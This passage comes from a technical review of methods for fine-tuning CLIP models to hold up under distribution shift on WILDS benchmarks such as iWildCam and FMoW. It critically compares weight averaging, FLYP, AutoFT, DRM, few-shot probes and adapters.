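Choosing $\alpha$ on the test data cannot explain the OOD gains here, because the fixed value of 0.5 already gives almost all of them. It is surprising that, on both datasets, averaging the weights of a good model with those of the poor zero-shot model gives a model that does better than either on new cameras and later years.

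On FMoW, weight averaging raises the OOD score by 3.5 points and barely changes the ID score, so it seems to add effective robustness. On iWildCam, it raises the ID score by 3.7 points and the OOD score by 6.2, but part of that OOD gain may come from having a better model overall. FLYP, which fine-tunes with the pretraining loss, gains about as much on both scores when the network grows from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14.

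The fine-tuned iWildCam model may also have been a weak starting point. The WILDS leaderboard, as Goyal and colleagues reproduce it, lists an ordinarily fine-tuned ViT-L with a macro F1 of 55.8 ID and 41.4 OOD, better than the 52.1 and 39.9 in the table, even though the leaderboard model apparently used a lower image resolution. Some of the 6.2-point gain may therefore come from WiSE-FT correcting imperfect tuning, which it is good at, in which case a carefully tuned model would gain less.

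### Model soups

A model soup is an average of the weights of several models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network with different settings, such as data augmentation. Because the soup doesn't depend on the zero-shot classifier, it is a useful comparison on datasets where that classifier performs poorly.

Goyal and colleagues list a model soup of more than 70 ViT-L models as the previous best entry on iWildCam, with a macro F1 of 57.6 ID (±1.9) and 43.3 OOD (±1.0). The ordinary ViT-L on the same leaderboard has 55.8 ID (±1.9) and 41.4 OOD (±0.5). The OOD gain of 1.9 points is modest for more than 70 training runs, and the ID gain of 1.8 points is smaller than the reported uncertainty. The soup's models were also fine-tuned with LP-FT, so averaging may not account for the whole difference.

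On iWildCam, WiSE-FT scored 46.1 and the soup 43.3, but Wortsman and colleagues used larger images for WiSE-FT, which probably matter a great deal on this benchmark. Goyal and colleagues say that soups also had the best reported scores on FMoW, but their leaderboard comparison covers only iWildCam.

### Conflicting results with ViT-B/16

Later papers applied WiSE-FT to the smaller ViT-B/16 and found much smaller gains. Li, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested weight averaging with ten fine-tuning methods in *Dual Risk Minimization*, a paper about a new training objective. The table gives the scores for ordinary full fine-tuning before and after averaging. The scores are macro F1 for iWildCam, average accuracy for FMoW ID and worst-region accuracy for FMoW OOD.

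| Paper and choice of $\alpha$ | iWildCam ID | iWildCam OOD | FMoW ID | FMoW OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues, best on ID validation | 48.1 → 48.1 | 35.0 → 35.0 | 68.5%, no gain | 39.2%, no gain |
| Li and colleagues, settings chosen on ID validation | 48.1 → 48.1 | 35.0 → 35.0 | 68.5% → 68.5% | 39.2% → 41.5% |
| Morelli and colleagues, $\alpha=0.5$ | 47.2 → 38.6 | 35.6 → 30.8 | 68.6% → 61.5% | 40.2% → 40.3% |
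| Morelli and colleagues, best $\alpha$ (0.8 on iWildCam, 0.9 on FMoW) | 47.2 → 44.8 | 35.6 → 33.1 | 68.6% → 69.2% | 40.2% → 42.1% |

The agreement between the top two rows on iWildCam is not a replication, because Li and colleagues say they reuse some published results, and their iWildCam scores match those of Goyal and colleagues down to the error margins. The scores before and after averaging are also identical, which almost certainly means that the selection rule chose $\alpha=1$ and did no averaging. So ID validation gave no reason to average on iWildCam, and the result does not show the OOD score at other values of $\alpha$.

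On FMoW, the apparent conflict may come from mixing scores from different training runs. Li and colleagues' 39.2% before averaging also matches Goyal and colleagues' score exactly. The 41.5% after averaging probably comes from new runs, because Goyal and colleagues' main table has no averaged FMoW scores to copy. If those runs scored above 39.2% before averaging, the real gain is smaller than 2.3 points.

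Li and colleagues' other results fit this suspicion. Averaging adds a mean of 1.4 points OOD for the five methods whose FMoW scores before averaging match Goyal and colleagues' figures, and 0.5 points for the other five. Another possible reason for the difference is that several methods in the second group already keep the model close to its pretrained weights, which leaves less for averaging to recover. Still, averaging improves all ten methods on FMoW's OOD images, so a small benefit is more likely than none.

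It is also unclear how Li and colleagues chose $\alpha$ in every case. For Lipsum-FT, one of the newer methods, averaging lowers the ID macro F1 on iWildCam from 50.7 to 48.4. That should rarely happen if they chose $\alpha$ by ID validation and allowed $\alpha=1$, unless they validated with accuracy instead of macro F1.

In Morelli and colleagues' iWildCam results, the best weight average scores lower than the fine-tuned model on both ID and OOD images. This would be impossible if both rows used the same network, because $\alpha=1$ is the fine-tuned model. They took the row for ordinary fine-tuning from an earlier paper, and their own fine-tuned model was probably weaker. The comparison therefore does not show that averaging lowers the score on iWildCam, and the 1.9-point gain on FMoW is uncertain for the same reason.

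The two WiSE-FT rows can at least be compared with each other. With ViT-B/16, the best $\alpha$ scores higher than 0.5 by 6.2 points ID and 2.3 OOD on iWildCam, and by 7.7 ID and 1.8 OOD on FMoW. The default of 0.5, which worked well for ViT-L/14@336px, is thus a poor choice for the smaller model.

### Whether a weak zero-shot model explains the small gains

The gains may be small because averaging with a model that classifies badly helps little. Wortsman and colleagues' results for ViT-L/14@336px allow a rough test, because they use the same network and $\alpha=0.5$ throughout. The last column gives the gain divided by the difference between 100 and the fine-tuned model's score.

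| OOD test set | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | WiSE-FT | Gain | Share of the distance to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1, accuracy | 92.5% | 95.9% | 97.6% | 1.7 | 41% |
| CIFAR-10.2 (another close copy of CIFAR-10), accuracy | 88.8% | 91.3% | 93.4% | 2.1 | 24% |
| ImageNet, average of five shifted sets | 73.3% | 68.6% | 76.9% | 8.3 | 26% |
| FMoW, worst-region accuracy | 23.8% | 46.0% | 49.5% | 3.5 | 6% |
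| iWildCam, macro F1 | 15.5 | 39.9 | 46.1 | 6.2 | 10% |

By this measure, averaging helps least on the two datasets where the zero-shot model is weakest. The best values of $\alpha$ are consistent with this. For ViT-B/16, the best OOD score comes at 0.4 on the shifted ImageNet sets, while Morelli and colleagues' best values on WILDS are 0.8 and 0.9. At 0.9, the averaged weights are only a tenth of the way from the fine-tuned weights to the pretrained ones, so the averaged model cannot differ much from the fine-tuned one.

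But zero-shot accuracy explains why the gain from averaging differs between datasets better than it explains why papers disagree. On iWildCam's OOD images, zero-shot macro F1 is very low for both ViT-L/14@336px (15.5) and ViT-B/16 (11.0), yet averaging gains 6.2 points with the larger model and nothing with the smaller one. Li and colleagues' FLYP results show no consistent trend with model size. Averaging adds 1.5 points OOD on iWildCam for ViT-B/16, 0.2 for ViT-L/14 and 1.7 for ViT-L/14@336px. Differences in tuning and in the choice of $\alpha$ therefore more plausibly explain the disagreement between papers than the quality of the zero-shot model does.

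Zero-shot accuracy may also be a poor measure of what the pretrained weights contribute. The linear probes on iWildCam showed that CLIP's image encoder is much better than its zero-shot score suggests. WiSE-FT averages in both that encoder and the zero-shot final layer, which classifies camera-trap images badly. Averaging only the encoder's weights and then retraining the final layer would separate the two effects. This should help less on FMoW, where the features seem to be weak.

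## Experiments that change the fine-tuning objective

Weight averaging repairs a model after fine-tuning. Other methods change the fine-tuning loss so that less needs repairing. Goyal and colleagues' FLYP ("finetune like you pretrain") is the simplest of these because it keeps the contrastive loss from CLIP's pretraining.

### How FLYP works

FLYP treats each label as a caption. One training step goes as follows:

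1. Draw a batch of 256 labelled images.
2. For each image, pick one of the dataset's sentence templates at random and insert the class name, which gives a caption such as "a photo of an impala".
3. Compute the contrastive loss on the 256 image-caption pairs.
4. Update the weights of both the image encoder and the text encoder.

After training, a FLYP model classifies images the way zero-shot CLIP does, without a separate final layer. In standard fine-tuning, each class has its own column of weights. FLYP produces all of these columns with one text encoder, so a training step that improves the embedding of "impala" can also move the embeddings of other antelopes.

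In pretraining, almost every caption in a batch is different. In fine-tuning, many are the same. Empty frames are so common in iWildCam that a batch contains roughly 90 of them, and for each one the loss counts only one of the 90 "empty" captions as correct. This looks wasteful, but some algebra shows that it does little harm. Suppose that all images of a class get the same caption, and that $n_k$ images in the batch belong to class $k$. For an image with embedding $u$ and class $c$, the image-to-caption half of the loss is

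$$-\log\frac{e^{\,s\,u\cdot v_c}}{\sum_k n_k\,e^{\,s\,u\cdot v_k}}=-\log\frac{e^{\,s\,u\cdot v_c+\ln n_c}}{\sum_k e^{\,s\,u\cdot v_k+\ln n_k}}+\ln n_c$$

The last term is a constant. The rest is the ordinary cross-entropy loss with $\ln n_k$ added to each class's logit, so classes that are more common in the batch get a larger bonus. If the batch has 90 empty frames, the bonus for the empty class is 4.5, which equals 0.045 of cosine similarity when $s$ is 100.

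The bonus applies only during training, so training puts less pressure on the model to learn that empty frames are common. At test time, the model should therefore predict rare species more readily than one trained with plain cross-entropy, and this would improve macro F1.

### FLYP's scores and ablations

Goyal and colleagues compared FLYP with full fine-tuning and with LP-FT. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals over five runs with ViT-B/16.

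| Dataset and metric | Full fine-tuning | LP-FT | FLYP |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam ID, macro F1 | 48.1 ± 0.5 | 49.7 ± 0.5 | 52.2 ± 0.6 |
| iWildCam OOD, macro F1 | 35.0 ± 0.5 | 34.7 ± 0.4 | 35.6 ± 1.2 |
| FMoW ID, accuracy | 68.5% ± 0.1 | 68.4% ± 0.2 | 68.6% ± 0.2 |
| FMoW OOD, worst-region accuracy | 39.2% ± 0.7 | 40.4% ± 1.0 | 41.3% ± 0.8 |

The OOD intervals on iWildCam all overlap. On FMoW, FLYP is clearly better than full fine-tuning, but its interval overlaps with LP-FT's. Goyal and colleagues report that FLYP beats full fine-tuning by an average of 4.2 points over seven OOD test sets. About nine-tenths of that gain comes from the five test sets that are versions of ImageNet.

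FLYP's clearest gain on WILDS is in ID macro F1 on iWildCam, with no such gain in ID accuracy on FMoW. Both results are consistent with the bonus for common classes causing the improvement, but the bonus cannot explain FLYP's 1.2-point gain on ImageNet, where the classes are about equally common. Adding the same bonus to ordinary cross-entropy would test this explanation directly.

Goyal and colleagues tried changing one part of FLYP at a time:

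| Change to FLYP | Dataset | Effect on ID score | Effect on OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy instead of the contrastive loss, still training both encoders | iWildCam | −2 | −0.6 |
| Text encoder frozen | iWildCam | −2.5 | −1.3 |
| Cross-entropy added to the contrastive loss with equal weight | iWildCam | −2.6 | −0.5 |
| Repeated captions of the same class removed from the loss | PatchCamelyon | −1.3 | – |
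| Batch of 128 instead of 256 | FMoW | – | −0.5 |

"Finetune Like You Pretrain" (FLYP) concludes that no single ingredient explains the method's success and that fine-tuning works best when it matches pretraining exactly. The ID results on iWildCam support this fairly well. The OOD effects are about as large as the uncertainty in FLYP's own score (±1.2), so they show little about performance on new cameras. A separate table in the same paper gives FLYP an OOD score of 38.1 on iWildCam, which is 2.5 points higher than the main result, a larger difference than any of the OOD effects above.

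With the larger ViT-L/14@336px and weight averaging, FLYP reached a macro F1 of 59.9 ID and 46.0 OOD on iWildCam. Goyal and colleagues presented the OOD score as the highest reported, 2.7 points above the model soup that led the WILDS leaderboard. But WiSE-FT had already reached 46.1 OOD with ordinary fine-tuning of the same network, so FLYP did better only on the training cameras, by about four points.

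### Searching for an objective with OOD images

No single loss need be best for every dataset, so Choi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *AutoFT*, let a search program choose one. Their objective is a weighted sum of nine terms:

- three losses that reward correct answers (cross-entropy, hinge loss and FLYP's contrastive loss)
- two terms that control how confident the predictions are
- two penalties on large weights
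- two penalties on distance from the pretrained weights

The program also chooses the learning rate, weight decay and random seed. It tries 500 combinations on each WILDS dataset. Each trial trains for only ten steps on ID data and then scores the model on 1,000 labelled images from the OOD validation set. The full training run on the ID data then uses the best combination. The search does not use data from the test cameras or, on FMoW, the test years.

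With ViT-B/16, AutoFT scores 38.3 OOD on iWildCam and 42.3% in FMoW's worst region, 2.7 and 1.0 points above FLYP. The gain on iWildCam depends on using OOD images in the search. When Choi and colleagues searched on ID validation images instead, the OOD score fell to 35.8, close to FLYP's 35.6, while the ID score rose from 51.0 to 52.3. Using more OOD images did not help, as a search with 10,000 scored 37.8. An objective found on FMoW scored only 35.5 on iWildCam, so a user would need labelled images from a second set of sources for each new task.

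AutoFT tunes on 1,000 out-of-distribution images, which a project with several camera sites can get by setting some sites aside. This makes AutoFT practical, but comparisons with methods tuned only on in-distribution data are uneven, because LP-FT or FLYP might also improve if tuned on the same images.

The amount of extra computation is also uncertain. Choi and colleagues put it at no more than 5% on most benchmarks, but 500 trials of ten steps add up to 5,000 steps, about half of a 20-epoch run on iWildCam with a batch size of 256.

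### Descriptions of what each class looks like

Li and colleagues use no OOD images in their method, dual risk minimization (DRM), and choose its settings on ID validation data. They argue that methods such as LP-FT and WiSE-FT are designed to preserve all the pretrained features, even those that describe backgrounds that will be different at a new site. DRM is designed to preserve the features that define the class.

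DRM first uses GPT-4 to write a short description of each class that leaves out its surroundings. For the cougar, GPT-4 wrote "a large, tawny cat with a muscular build and a small head." For FMoW, GPT-4 wrote six sentences per land use, covering only what is visible from above.

Li and colleagues tested on 19,097 ImageNet photographs whether the descriptions track the object rather than the background. Removing the background lowered an image's similarity to an ordinary prompt by 31% and to the description by 10%. Removing the object lowered similarity to the ordinary prompt by 2% and to the description by 56%. They did not repeat the test on camera-trap images, where the animal is often small or half hidden.

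Before fine-tuning, the original CLIP model compares every training image with the descriptions and produces a soft label, a set of probabilities over the classes. Let $\xi$ be the exponential of 100 times the image's similarity to the description of its own class. The probability for that class is

$$\gamma=\frac{\xi-\xi_{\min}}{\xi_{\max}-\xi_{\min}}$$

where the minimum and maximum are over all training images of the class. Suppose that the similarities of the cougar images range from 0.22 to 0.27 (the numbers are invented). An image with 0.265 gets a probability of 60% for cougar, and one with 0.25 gets 13%. The other classes share the rest. The image that fits the description best gets 100%.

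DRM then minimises two losses together:

$$L=L_{\mathrm{FLYP}}+\lambda\,L_{\mathrm{soft}}$$

The method uses two losses. The first is FLYP's loss with the true labels and ordinary prompts, and the second is a cross-entropy loss that compares images with the descriptions, using the soft labels. At test time, the model averages the predictions from the prompts and the descriptions. Li and colleagues present the second loss as a stand-in for the model's error in the worst possible environment, arguing that a new background cannot mislead a model that uses only class-defining features. The soft labels only estimate what such a model would predict, so the method has no guarantee for the worst case.

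On ViT-B/16, DRM scores 40.0 ± 0.6 OOD on iWildCam, compared with 35.6 for FLYP, and 45.9% ± 1.1 in FMoW's worst region, compared with 41.3%. Both gains are well outside the confidence intervals. The FMoW result is better evidence of robustness because the two methods have nearly the same ID accuracy there, 68.7% for DRM and 68.6% for FLYP.

Ablations on iWildCam with ViT-L/14 show where the gain comes from:

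| Version | ID macro F1 | OOD macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FLYP | 56.0 | 41.9 |
| Descriptions added, but with the true labels instead of soft labels | 57.3 | 45.1 |
| DRM | 61.8 | 49.2 |
| DRM with soft labels that skip the rescaling | 32.1 | 24.2 |

A second set of sentences accounts for 3.2 of the 7.3 points, and the soft labels for the other 4.1. The method fails badly without the rescaling, so the pretrained model's raw predictions are unreliable on camera-trap images, which fits CLIP's very low zero-shot score there. The choice of language model matters much less. On ViT-B/16, descriptions from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 gave 39.2 OOD, compared with 40.0 for GPT-4.

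Li and colleagues did not test DRM on Camelyon17. They found that GPT-4 described classes inaccurately in some medical fields, including breast histology, so DRM may not work on tissue images without help from pathologists.

### Penalties for moving away from the pretrained model

Many other methods add a penalty that keeps the fine-tuned model's weights, features or outputs close to those of the original. Li and colleagues tested four recent ones, CLIPood, TPGM, Lipsum-FT and CaRot, with ViT-B/16. The four methods had OOD scores between 34.3 and 36.6 on iWildCam and between 39.6% and 41.3% on FMoW, compared with 35.0 and 39.2% for full fine-tuning. These penalties therefore add little on WILDS.

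*Feed Two Birds with One Scone* randomly distorts each training image to imitate a distribution shift. One penalty term is the squared difference between the fine-tuned and original models' outputs on the distorted image. A second term penalises differences between the fine-tuned model's predictions for the distorted and undistorted versions.

On iWildCam with ViT-B/16, this method has an OOD macro F1 of 39.3, against 22.3 for full fine-tuning in the same paper. Most of the 17-point gap is due to a weak baseline. Goyal and colleagues got 35.0 from full fine-tuning of the same model, which would reduce the gain to about four points. The two papers report almost identical zero-shot scores for ViT-B/16, so they probably used the same test images but trained the baseline differently. With ViT-L/14, the method scores 43.4, below the 45.4 for full fine-tuning in the method's own paper.

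On FMoW, *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* reports an average OOD accuracy of 62.2% with ViT-B/16, one point above full fine-tuning. It does not report worst-region accuracy, and its description of the data does not match the official split.

Morelli and colleagues proposed a fine-tuning method in 2026 that uses sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's internal representation as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The iWildCam score they list for ordinary fine-tuning of ViT-B/16 is also close to 35, which is further evidence that 22.3 is too low.

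### Changing the training images

Targeted augmentation changes the training images but not the loss. The user identifies something that varies between sources but should not affect the answer, then randomises it. Gao and colleagues did this for iWildCam with Copy-Paste, which cuts an animal out of one frame and pastes it onto an empty frame from another camera, so the network sees the same animal against several backgrounds. The new background comes from a camera that also records the species, because habitat is a useful clue.

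Choi and colleagues list a macro F1 of 50.2 ± 1.6 ID and 36.5 ± 0.9 OOD for a ResNet-50 trained with Copy-Paste, compared with 47.0 and 31.0 for the WILDS baseline, which has the same architecture. The OOD gain of 5.5 points is larger than any difference between full fine-tuning, LP-FT and FLYP on ViT-B/16, and it brings the smaller ResNet-50 level with ViT-B/16 trained with FLYP. Image resolution may be part of the reason, since the WILDS baseline takes larger images than ViT-B/16.

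DRM can also help a model pretrained without captions. Li and colleagues used it to fine-tune an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 with soft labels from CLIP ViT-L/14, and the model's OOD score rose from 33.7 to as much as 39.1.

Stain colour varies between hospitals in Camelyon17, which makes it the natural target for augmentation. Gao and colleagues randomised it, and Miller and colleagues had already found that random colour changes raised OOD accuracy on this dataset. This approach requires knowing in advance what varies. Unlike stain colour, the ways buildings in Africa changed between 2013 and 2016 are hard to name and alter, and cutting and pasting would not reproduce them on FMoW.

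### The highest scores

All the highest scores for iWildCam and FMoW below come from OpenAI's CLIP models of 2021. "Averaged" means combined with WiSE-FT.

| Dataset and OOD metric | Method and model | ID | OOD | OOD images used to tune or adapt | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, macro F1 | AutoFT, averaged, ViT-L/14@336px | 63.5 | 52.0 | 1,000 labelled validation images | Choi and colleagues, own method |
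| | DRM, averaged, ViT-L/14@336px | – | 51.8 | None | Li and colleagues, own method |
| | DRM, averaged, ViT-L/14 | 61.6 | 49.8 | None | Li and colleagues, own method |
| | FLYP, averaged, ViT-L/14@336px | 59.9 | 46.0 | None | Goyal and colleagues, own method |
| FMoW, worst-region accuracy | DRM, averaged, ViT-L/14@336px | 73.8% | 53.1% | None | Li and colleagues, own method |
| | AutoFT, averaged, ViT-L/14@336px | 72.1% | 51.8% | 1,000 labelled validation images | Choi and colleagues, own method |
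| | FLYP, averaged, ViT-L/14@336px | 72.6% | 50.7% | None | Li and colleagues, who reran it |
| | Fine-tuning with the first layer frozen, ViT-L/14@336px | 68.3% | 50.3% | Not stated | Copied by Choi and colleagues from earlier work |
| Camelyon17, accuracy | Adapted systems on a frozen ViT-L/14 | – | 96% | A few unlabelled images from the new hospital | Listed by Chi and colleagues |
| | WILDS baseline, DenseNet-121 | 93.2% | 70.3% | OOD validation set | Koh and colleagues, own baseline |

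AutoFT and DRM are tied on iWildCam, since their confidence intervals overlap. Li and colleagues claim the record for DRM, but they compare it with the 47.1 that FLYP scored in their own runs and omit AutoFT's 52.0. DRM is the more useful result if it holds up elsewhere, because it needs no OOD labels, but both scores were reported by the groups that developed the methods.

Copied baselines also make the evidence look broader than it is. The FLYP, AutoFT and DRM papers all report a score of 35.6 for FLYP with ViT-B/16 on iWildCam, with the same margin of error, because the two later papers reuse published results.

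### How much comes from the method

Li and colleagues ran FLYP and DRM on several sizes of CLIP, so the method's contribution can be separated from the model's. The table starts from full fine-tuning of ViT-B/16 and makes one change at a time.

| Change | iWildCam OOD, macro F1 | FMoW OOD, worst-region accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, ViT-B/16 | 35.0 | 39.2% |
| FLYP instead of cross-entropy | 35.6 (+0.6) | 41.3% (+2.1) |
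| Weight averaging | 37.1 (+1.5) | 42.0% (+0.7) |
| ViT-L/14@336px instead of ViT-B/16 | 47.1 (+10.0) | 50.7% (+8.7) |
| DRM instead of FLYP | 51.8 (+4.7) | 53.1% (+2.4) |

The larger model and images account for about 60% of the total gain on both datasets. If DRM comes before the change of model, the model's share stays at about 60% on iWildCam but falls to half on FMoW.

Network size contributes more than resolution on iWildCam. Without weight averaging, moving from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14 adds 6.3 points with FLYP and 9.2 with DRM, and widening the images from 224 to 336 pixels adds another 3.5 and 2.2. ViT-L/14 has slightly smaller patches, so the change of network also adds a little detail. The wider images more than double the number of patches, from 256 to 576, but the 336-pixel model was also pretrained for an extra epoch, which may explain part of its gain.

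Of the methods tuned only on ID data, only DRM improves greatly on full fine-tuning on both datasets. On iWildCam, switching from FLYP to DRM with a ViT-B/16 raises OOD performance by 4.4 points, about two-thirds of the gain from moving up to ViT-L/14, and adds only about 20% to training compute.

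## Experiments with few labelled images, learned prompts and adapters

Almost all the fine-tuned models described so far used every available labelled image for training (129,809 photographs for iWildCam). A new conservation project may have only a few thousand. A network with tens of millions of weights can memorise a set that small, so researchers have tested whether training fewer weights works better. They have also tested whether, with so few images, CLIP keeps any advantage over other pretrained models.

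### A benchmark with a few thousand images

Singh and colleagues drew three subsets from each of three training sets. The iWildCam subsets have 1,370, 12,973 and 25,931 images, with at least one image of every class. The Camelyon17 subsets have 3,000, 15,000 and 30,000 patches, half of which show tumour. The ImageNet subsets have 1, 5 and about 13 images per class.

On each subset, a new classifier was trained on the features of a frozen pretrained network. The table gives averages over the three subset sizes for ViT-B/16 networks. MSN, like DINO, learns from ImageNet photographs without labels. It is trained to give a partly masked image the same representation as the whole image. ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. All scores are accuracy averaged over classes, and the OOD scores come from the OOD validation sets.

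| Pretraining | iWildCam ID | iWildCam OOD | Camelyon17 ID | Camelyon17 OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 9.7% | 16.8% | 50.5% | 51.6% |
| CLIP | 23.8% | 19.1% | 84.9% | 77.3% |
| ImageNet-21k, with labels | 16.8% | 16.9% | 85.2% | 81.1% |
| ImageNet, with labels | 22.3% | 18.6% | 83.4% | 83.2% |
| ImageNet, MSN | 24.8% | 19.7% | 86.4% | 78.8% |
| ImageNet, DINO | 27.4% | 19.8% | 86.9% | 84.3% |

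DINO beat CLIP by 7.0 points on Camelyon17's OOD patches but by only 0.7 points on iWildCam's OOD images. ImageNet-21k, though larger, did worse than ordinary ImageNet as a pretraining set on the OOD images of both datasets. Larger networks were not reliably better either, since the smaller ViT-S/16 gave the best OOD scores on iWildCam (with MSN) and on Camelyon17 (with DINO).

The choice of classifier matters almost as much as the choice of pretrained network. With MSN's ViT-S/16 on Camelyon17, logistic regression had an OOD accuracy of 69.7%, and a cosine-similarity classifier had 75.7%. On iWildCam, assigning each image to the class with the nearest average embedding gave 20.7% OOD. Logistic regression gave 20.0% OOD but was two points better on ID images.

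### Fine-tuning on small subsets

Singh and colleagues then tested methods meant to improve robustness: LP-FT, WiSE-FT, and a model soup, which adds fine-tuned models one at a time, up to nine, and keeps each only if it raises ID accuracy. The table gives OOD accuracy for ViT-B/16. For the DINO reference, they trained only a classifier on the subsets but all the weights on the full training set. The scores for DINO with LP-FT are the reference scores plus the changes they report.

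| Dataset | Model and method | Smallest subset | Middle subset | Largest subset | Full training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | DINO, reference | 13.8% | 21.9% | 23.8% | 43.0% |
| | DINO, LP-FT | 18.4% | 27.1% | 30.2% | 42.7% |
| | CLIP, LP-FT | 19.9% | 23.9% | 29.8% | 33.9% |
| | CLIP, model soup | 16.8% | 22.7% | 25.1% | 35.1% |
| | CLIP, WiSE-FT | 22.9% | 31.6% | 35.4% | 44.9% |
| Camelyon17 | DINO, reference | 86.4% | 83.9% | 82.7% | 81.8% |
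| | DINO, LP-FT | 85.4% | 79.5% | 80.2% | 90.4% |
| | CLIP, LP-FT | 80.8% | 76.8% | 71.0% | 87.7% |
| | CLIP, model soup | 76.2% | 78.7% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
| | CLIP, WiSE-FT | 88.9% | 86.8% | 87.8% | 94.4% |

WiSE-FT with CLIP has the highest OOD score at every size on both datasets. It was also the only method that improved robustness significantly across all three datasets. To count as significant, a method had to raise OOD accuracy above the reference model's and more than one standard deviation above the fitted line, both on the full set and on most of the subsets. (One of the paper's tables gives WiSE-FT a loss of 4.8 points on the smallest Camelyon17 subset, but the accuracies imply a gain of nearly 10 points, so the rows were probably mixed up.)

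On Camelyon17, however, the gain comes from full fine-tuning that starts from a final layer made of sentence embeddings, not from averaging. Singh and colleagues tried $\alpha$ values of 0, 0.5 and 1 and chose 1 by ID accuracy, which gives the fine-tuned model with no averaging. At $\alpha = 0.5$, OOD accuracy on the full set was 70.6%, compared with 94.3% at $\alpha = 1$. It is surprising that the sentence-embedding start did so much better than LP-FT's, given that zero-shot CLIP is near chance on these patches.

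On iWildCam they did use $\alpha=0.5$, but they do not report the fine-tuned model's score before averaging. Morelli and colleagues found that the same setting lowered macro F1 for ViT-B/16. The different metrics might explain the conflict. Class-averaged accuracy is the share of each species' images that the model labels correctly, averaged over species, so a model that predicts rare species too often can still score well. Macro F1 also penalizes false positives.

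### Why zero-shot CLIP looks both robust and not robust on iWildCam

With the full training set, zero-shot CLIP has an effective robustness of +8.5 points on iWildCam and a relative robustness of −23.2. The line that Singh and colleagues fitted to ImageNet-pretrained models is

$$\beta(x)=\mathrm{logit}^{-1}\big(0.850\,\mathrm{logit}(x)-0.496\big)$$

Zero-shot CLIP's ID accuracy is 9.7%, for which the line predicts 8.4% OOD. Its actual OOD accuracy is 16.8%, 8.5 points above the line. Relative robustness instead compares the 16.8% with the 40.0% OOD accuracy of an MSN network fine-tuned on the full training set. CLIP is more accurate OOD than other models with similarly low ID accuracy, but far less accurate than the fine-tuned network.

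The positive sign partly reflects the mix of species in the two test sets, since zero-shot CLIP was not trained on either. The negative sign depends on the size of the training set. With 1,370 images, the MSN reference gets only 14.2%, so zero-shot CLIP's relative robustness becomes +2.6. Because both numbers are then positive, zero-shot CLIP counts as an improvement in robustness, even though it misclassifies five out of six images in the average class.

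### Few-shot CLIP against a vision-only model

Vogt-Lowell and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about CLIP. They trained CLIP ViT-B/32 and a vision-only ViT-B/32 on fractions of FMoW and iWildCam, with three runs for each setting. These are the scores on the OOD test sets:

| Dataset and metric | Training data used | Vision-only, linear probe | CLIP, linear probe | Vision-only, full fine-tuning | CLIP, full fine-tuning |
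|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW, accuracy | 3% | 22.7% | 30.8% | 24.3% | 37.9% |
| | 10% | 27.0% | 35.4% | 37.6% | 45.2% |
| | 100% | 31.8% | 40.4% | 49.2% | 55.6% |
| iWildCam, macro F1 | 3% | 13.9 | 15.9 | 9.7 | 18.2 |
| | 10% | 16.6 | 18.2 | 13.5 | 22.1 |
| | 100% | 19.7 | 23.5 | 19.9 | 25.4 |

CLIP scores highest in every comparison in the table. Under full fine-tuning, its lead on FMoW is 13.6 points with 3% of the data and 6.4 points with all of it. On iWildCam, the lead is about 8.5 points at both 3% and 10%, and 5.5 points with all the data. With all the data, averaging the weights from the last ten epochs raised CLIP's scores to 58.0% on FMoW and 27.8 on iWildCam, but it gave no gain with 3% of FMoW.

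The disagreement with Singh and colleagues most likely comes from the choice of vision-only model. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues used a weak one, a ViT-B/32 whose pretraining data they do not specify. With all the training data, it scores 49.2% on FMoW and 19.9 on iWildCam, compared with 53.0% and 31.0 for the older convolutional networks of the WILDS baselines. Singh and colleagues compared CLIP with DINO and MSN, which are much stronger.

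Freezing the network is a less likely explanation. Singh and colleagues trained only a classifier when they compared pretraining methods, which might have hidden an advantage CLIP gains from full fine-tuning. But DINO still beat CLIP on iWildCam at every size except the smallest when both models were trained with LP-FT.

Some of the disagreement also comes from the choice of datasets. Singh and colleagues did not test FMoW, where CLIP has its clearest lead, and Vogt-Lowell and colleagues did not test Camelyon17, where DINO has its clearest lead. On iWildCam, the one WILDS dataset in both studies, the gaps between frozen models are small. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues chose learning rates by OOD score, but this should not favour CLIP much because they did so for both models.

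### How learned prompts and adapters work

A learned prompt replaces the words around a class name with numbers that training can adjust. CLIP's text encoder first turns each word of "a photo of an ocelot" into a vector, which has 512 numbers in the ViT-B/16 model. CoOp, a method by Zhou and colleagues, keeps the vector for "ocelot" and replaces the rest with vectors trained to classify the labelled images, while both encoders stay frozen. With 16 vectors shared by all classes, CoOp trains 8,192 parameters.

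Zhou and colleagues' later method, CoCoOp, adds a small network that shifts the prompt vectors for each image. This takes a lot of computation, because the text encoder has to run again for every image.

Adapters leave the prompts alone. CLIP-Adapter passes the image embedding $g$ through a small two-layer network and mixes the result with the original embedding. Tip-Adapter stores the embeddings $g_i$ of the labelled images and compares each new image with them. The score for class $c$ is

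$$s\,g\cdot v_c+a\sum_{i\,:\,y_i=c}e^{-b(1-g\cdot g_i)}$$

where $v_c$ is the sentence embedding, $y_i$ is the label of stored image $i$, and $a$ and $b$ are settings. Suppose $b$ is 5.5 and a new photograph has a similarity of 0.9 to a stored ocelot and 0.6 to a stored impala (the numbers are invented). The ocelot adds 0.58 to its class's sum and the impala 0.11. This needs no training, although a variant also trains the stored embeddings.

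The table gives the number of trained parameters for ViT-B/16 on iWildCam's 182 classes, assuming typical sizes for each method.

| Method | What training changes | Trained parameters |
|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 16 prompt vectors | 8,192 |
| CoCoOp | 4 prompt vectors and a small network | About 35,000 |
| Linear probe | The final layer | 93,184 |
| CLIP-Adapter | A two-layer network after the image encoder | About 131,000 |
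| Tip-Adapter, 16 images per class | Nothing, or the stored embeddings | 0, or about 1.5 million |
| Full fine-tuning | The whole image encoder | About 86 million |

### Prompts on everyday photographs and on camera traps

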